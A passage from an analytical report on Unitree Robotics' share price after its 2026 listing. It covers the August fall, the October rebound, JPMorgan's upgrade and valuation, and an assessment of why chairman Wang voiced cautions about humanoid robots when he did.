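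The shares had already fallen from 1,100 yuan to 845 the day before Wang spoke, and the contents of his speech weren't new to anyone who followed the company. Traders could have been watching live, though, and a few might have sold on what they heard if he started well before 9:52. The reports don't say when he began.

Buyers had a more obvious reason to sell. First-day trading totalled 23.16 billion yuan, an average of about 903 yuan per share traded. The typical first-day buyer was losing money by the close and had lost nearly a quarter a day later. Those who had bought in the offer could still sell at a large profit. On the morning of the fall, traders quoted in 金融界's *一日狂欢一日降温！宇树科技次日大跌超14%* (2026) blamed profit-taking, and analysts in Global Times' *Unitree Robotics shares plunge 18% on 2nd trading day* (2026) called the fall a normal adjustment.

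CXMT's shares kept climbing after a similar debut and made it the most valuable company in China, so Unitree's shares weren't bound to fall. But CXMT, which was selling memory chips during a shortage, had more to support its share price than Unitree, whose growth was slowing.

Unitree's shares kept falling after 20 August. The table uses closing prices, and the figure for 15 October is worked out from the later rebound.

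| Date in 2026 | Price, yuan | Gain on the offer price | Value of the company, billion yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 August | 845.00 | 460% | 342 |
| 20 August | 687.00 | 356% | 278 |
| 24 August | 603.08 | 300% | 244 |
| 2 September | 546.02 | 262% | 221 |
| 9 October | 432.00 | 186% | 175 |
| 15 October | About 405 | 169% | 164 |
| 28 October | 695.90 | 361% | 281 |
| 29 October | 662.39 | 339% | 268 |

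On 24 August alone the shares lost 10.3%. Liao and Hu (2026), in *China’s Unitree Loses Nearly USD15 Billion in Market Cap*, report several possible causes. Other large share offers were competing for investors' money, and Unitree had said its adjusted profit for the first half of the year might fall by as much as 22%. On 23 August, its robots had also finished the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing without a medal, and a rival's robot had jumped 2.88 metres, above the two metres Unitree had advertised just before listing.

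### The October rebound

The shares fell at first after Wang shortened his estimate in a speech on 12 October. Google Finance's *Yushu Technology Co Ltd* gives a price of 432 yuan on 9 October, the last trading day before the speech, and by 15 October the price was about 6% lower. The rise began on 16 October. Investors may have taken a few days to notice the new forecast, but the four-day delay makes a direct effect hard to establish.

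The shares gained 71.78% from 16 to 28 October, according to 证券时报. *股价反弹超60%，宇树能否撑起增长预期？* attributes this mainly to the small number of tradable shares, which had also magnified the rise in August. Shares in other Chinese companies connected with robots and physical AI were also rising. The same article mentions reports that China's securities regulator had informally slowed the listing of some humanoid makers and was checking whether their revenue and customers were real. Any such slowdown may have helped Unitree by keeping its shares scarce.

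During the rally, JPMorgan raised its rating from "underweight", its advice to hold less of a share than usual, straight to "overweight", and raised its price target from 300 to 995 yuan. 张 (2026), in *宇树科技Q3营收同比增长69.93%*, reports that the bank cited Wang's statement of 22 October that the breakthrough might come in one to two years, or two to three. The upgrade can't have started the rally, which was already under way, but it may have prolonged it.

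JPMorgan contrasted the new forecast with Wang's earlier remark that the breakthrough could take up to ten years. The contrast is fair for his slow case but exaggerates the change in his best case, which had shortened only from 2–3 years to 1–2 years.

JPMorgan's sales forecasts raise another doubt, because nearly all the increase comes from assuming that Unitree will win a larger share of the market. The bank now expects Unitree to sell 111,600 humanoids in 2028, or 21% of the world market, up from 41,600, or 8%. The new forecast implies a world market of about 530,000 robots, barely more than the 520,000 implied by the old one, though a quicker breakthrough should make the whole market larger. Wang's timetable is a weak reason to expect Unitree to gain share, because rivals would benefit from the same advances in AI.

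The target is high even if the forecasts prove right. At 995 yuan a share, Unitree would be worth about 402 billion yuan, or about 126 times the 3.2 billion yuan in adjusted profit that JPMorgan expects in 2028. An investor who paid that price would be counting on rapid growth well into the 2030s.

At about the same time, in late October, Unitree published two risk notices to investors because of exceptional movements in its share price. According to 金融界, the company said that on 26 October its shares stood at 465.22 times its earnings over the previous twelve months, compared with 38.54 times for its industry. It added that its valuation could fall if large-scale use of humanoids came later than expected.

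The price-to-earnings ratio of 465 isn't directly comparable with the offer's 219, because the latest twelve months of profit no longer included the one-off charge. This made earnings larger and the ratio smaller. On the same basis as the offer's, the ratio would have been roughly 1,000 at late October's prices.

On 29 October, the day after Unitree published its third-quarter results, the shares fell 4.8% to 662.39 yuan. At that price, anyone who had bought at the close on the first day of trading was still down more than a fifth, while investors who had bought at the offer price had more than quadrupled their money.

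### Why Wang gave his cautions when he did

In the reports of the August speech, Wang doesn't connect it with the share price. According to 金融界, he didn't mention the price or the company's market value on stage. Any account of his motive is therefore an inference from the dates and from what he said on other occasions.

The dates need little explanation. The organisers had announced by 10 July that the conference would run from 19 to 23 August, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *World Robot Conference 2026 to Start on August 19* (2026). Unitree announced its share offer timetable on 30 July, with subscriptions on 10 August, according to China Daily's *Unitree Robotics to launch STAR Market IPO* (2026). Wang had spoken at the conference a year earlier, so he needed no special reason to appear again.

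Unitree may still have wanted the two events to coincide. It knew the conference dates when it launched the offer. The organisers had named 19 August "Release Day", for new products and other announcements, so a listing that day was bound to attract attention. The 20th was "Procurement Day", when suppliers would meet buyers, and a speech about turning exhibits into products suited that audience. The schedule explains when Wang spoke, but not why he dwelt on what his robots couldn't do.

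He was most likely repeating views he had held for some time. He had made similar complaints at the 2025 conference and in February 2026, and in July he had already said the breakthrough was at least two to three years away. Unitree's prospectus also listed slowing growth and unstable results first among its special risk warnings, according to 钛媒体, a Chinese technology outlet. Investors could therefore read the cautions before they could buy shares, though the speech reached a much larger audience.

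Wang's online meeting on 7 August with people considering the offer fits this less well. He said he wanted robots to take over strenuous and dangerous work and to serve society sooner, National Business Daily reports. Asked whether the listing put managers under pressure, he said there was pressure but even more motivation, and promised shareholders good results, according to Yicai. Neither report has him mentioning robots that fail when someone moves an object. Both are only a few paragraphs long, so he may have said more, but he seems to have talked more about robots' promise with investors and more about their limits with engineers.

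A legal duty to warn is a poor explanation for the speech, because Wang couldn't have met such a duty by speaking at a trade fair. China's Securities Law requires a company's disclosures to be true, accurate and complete, and the securities regulator doesn't let companies use press events in place of formal announcements. Companies meet the duty through formal documents such as Unitree's prospectus, which has a warning on its cover that STAR Market companies spend heavily on research and have unstable results, and details the risks inside. The October notices, which gave an exact price-to-earnings ratio, are another example.

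The law may have influenced him less directly. Once Unitree was listed, an extravagant promise from its chairman could have misled shareholders and caused trouble with the regulator. This would explain some care in his wording, but not why he included the details about slow assembly and the last few millimetres, which he could have left out. It also fits badly with his much bolder forecasts in October and November.

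Wang may also have wanted to lower expectations. An article on 虎嗅, published a few hours before he spoke, argued that he would now have to manage public investors' expectations as well as build robots. He had good reason to try, because Unitree was valued at 200 times its sales while its adjusted profit was falling. The drop on 20 August cost him about 13.7 billion yuan on paper, but he couldn't have cashed in most of that, because he owned 21% of the company directly and only 7.44% of its shares could trade.

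His later behaviour could be read the same way, as an attempt to steady the price, since he was cautious when the shares were at 845 yuan and optimistic when they had fallen by half. But he repeated the shorter forecast on 22 October, in the middle of the rally, and went further on 4 November by naming 2027. Someone trying to cool the shares would have been more cautious then. The release of GPT-6, which he gave as his reason, explains the change at least as well.

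Even the August speech included optimistic predictions, so calming investors was probably not Wang's main aim. He said the alignment problem was certain to be solved within the next few years, The Paper reports. He ended by saying that progress would be somewhat faster than he had estimated, according to 科学网, a Chinese science news site.

Those two remarks also count against a real loss of confidence. So does Unitree's decision to spend about a third of the money it raised on AI models, although it had made that plan months earlier. The main evidence for a loss of confidence is that the slow case in his forecast became longer, which Quiroz-Gutierrez treated as a shift in his views. If his views did shift, the change didn't last, because he was giving short estimates again within eight weeks.

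The schedule and Wang's existing opinions therefore explain nearly all of what happened. The possible ten-year wait, which may have been new in August, is the only caution he could plausibly have added to cool expectations. A draft of the speech from before 19 August would show whether the listing changed what he planned to say.
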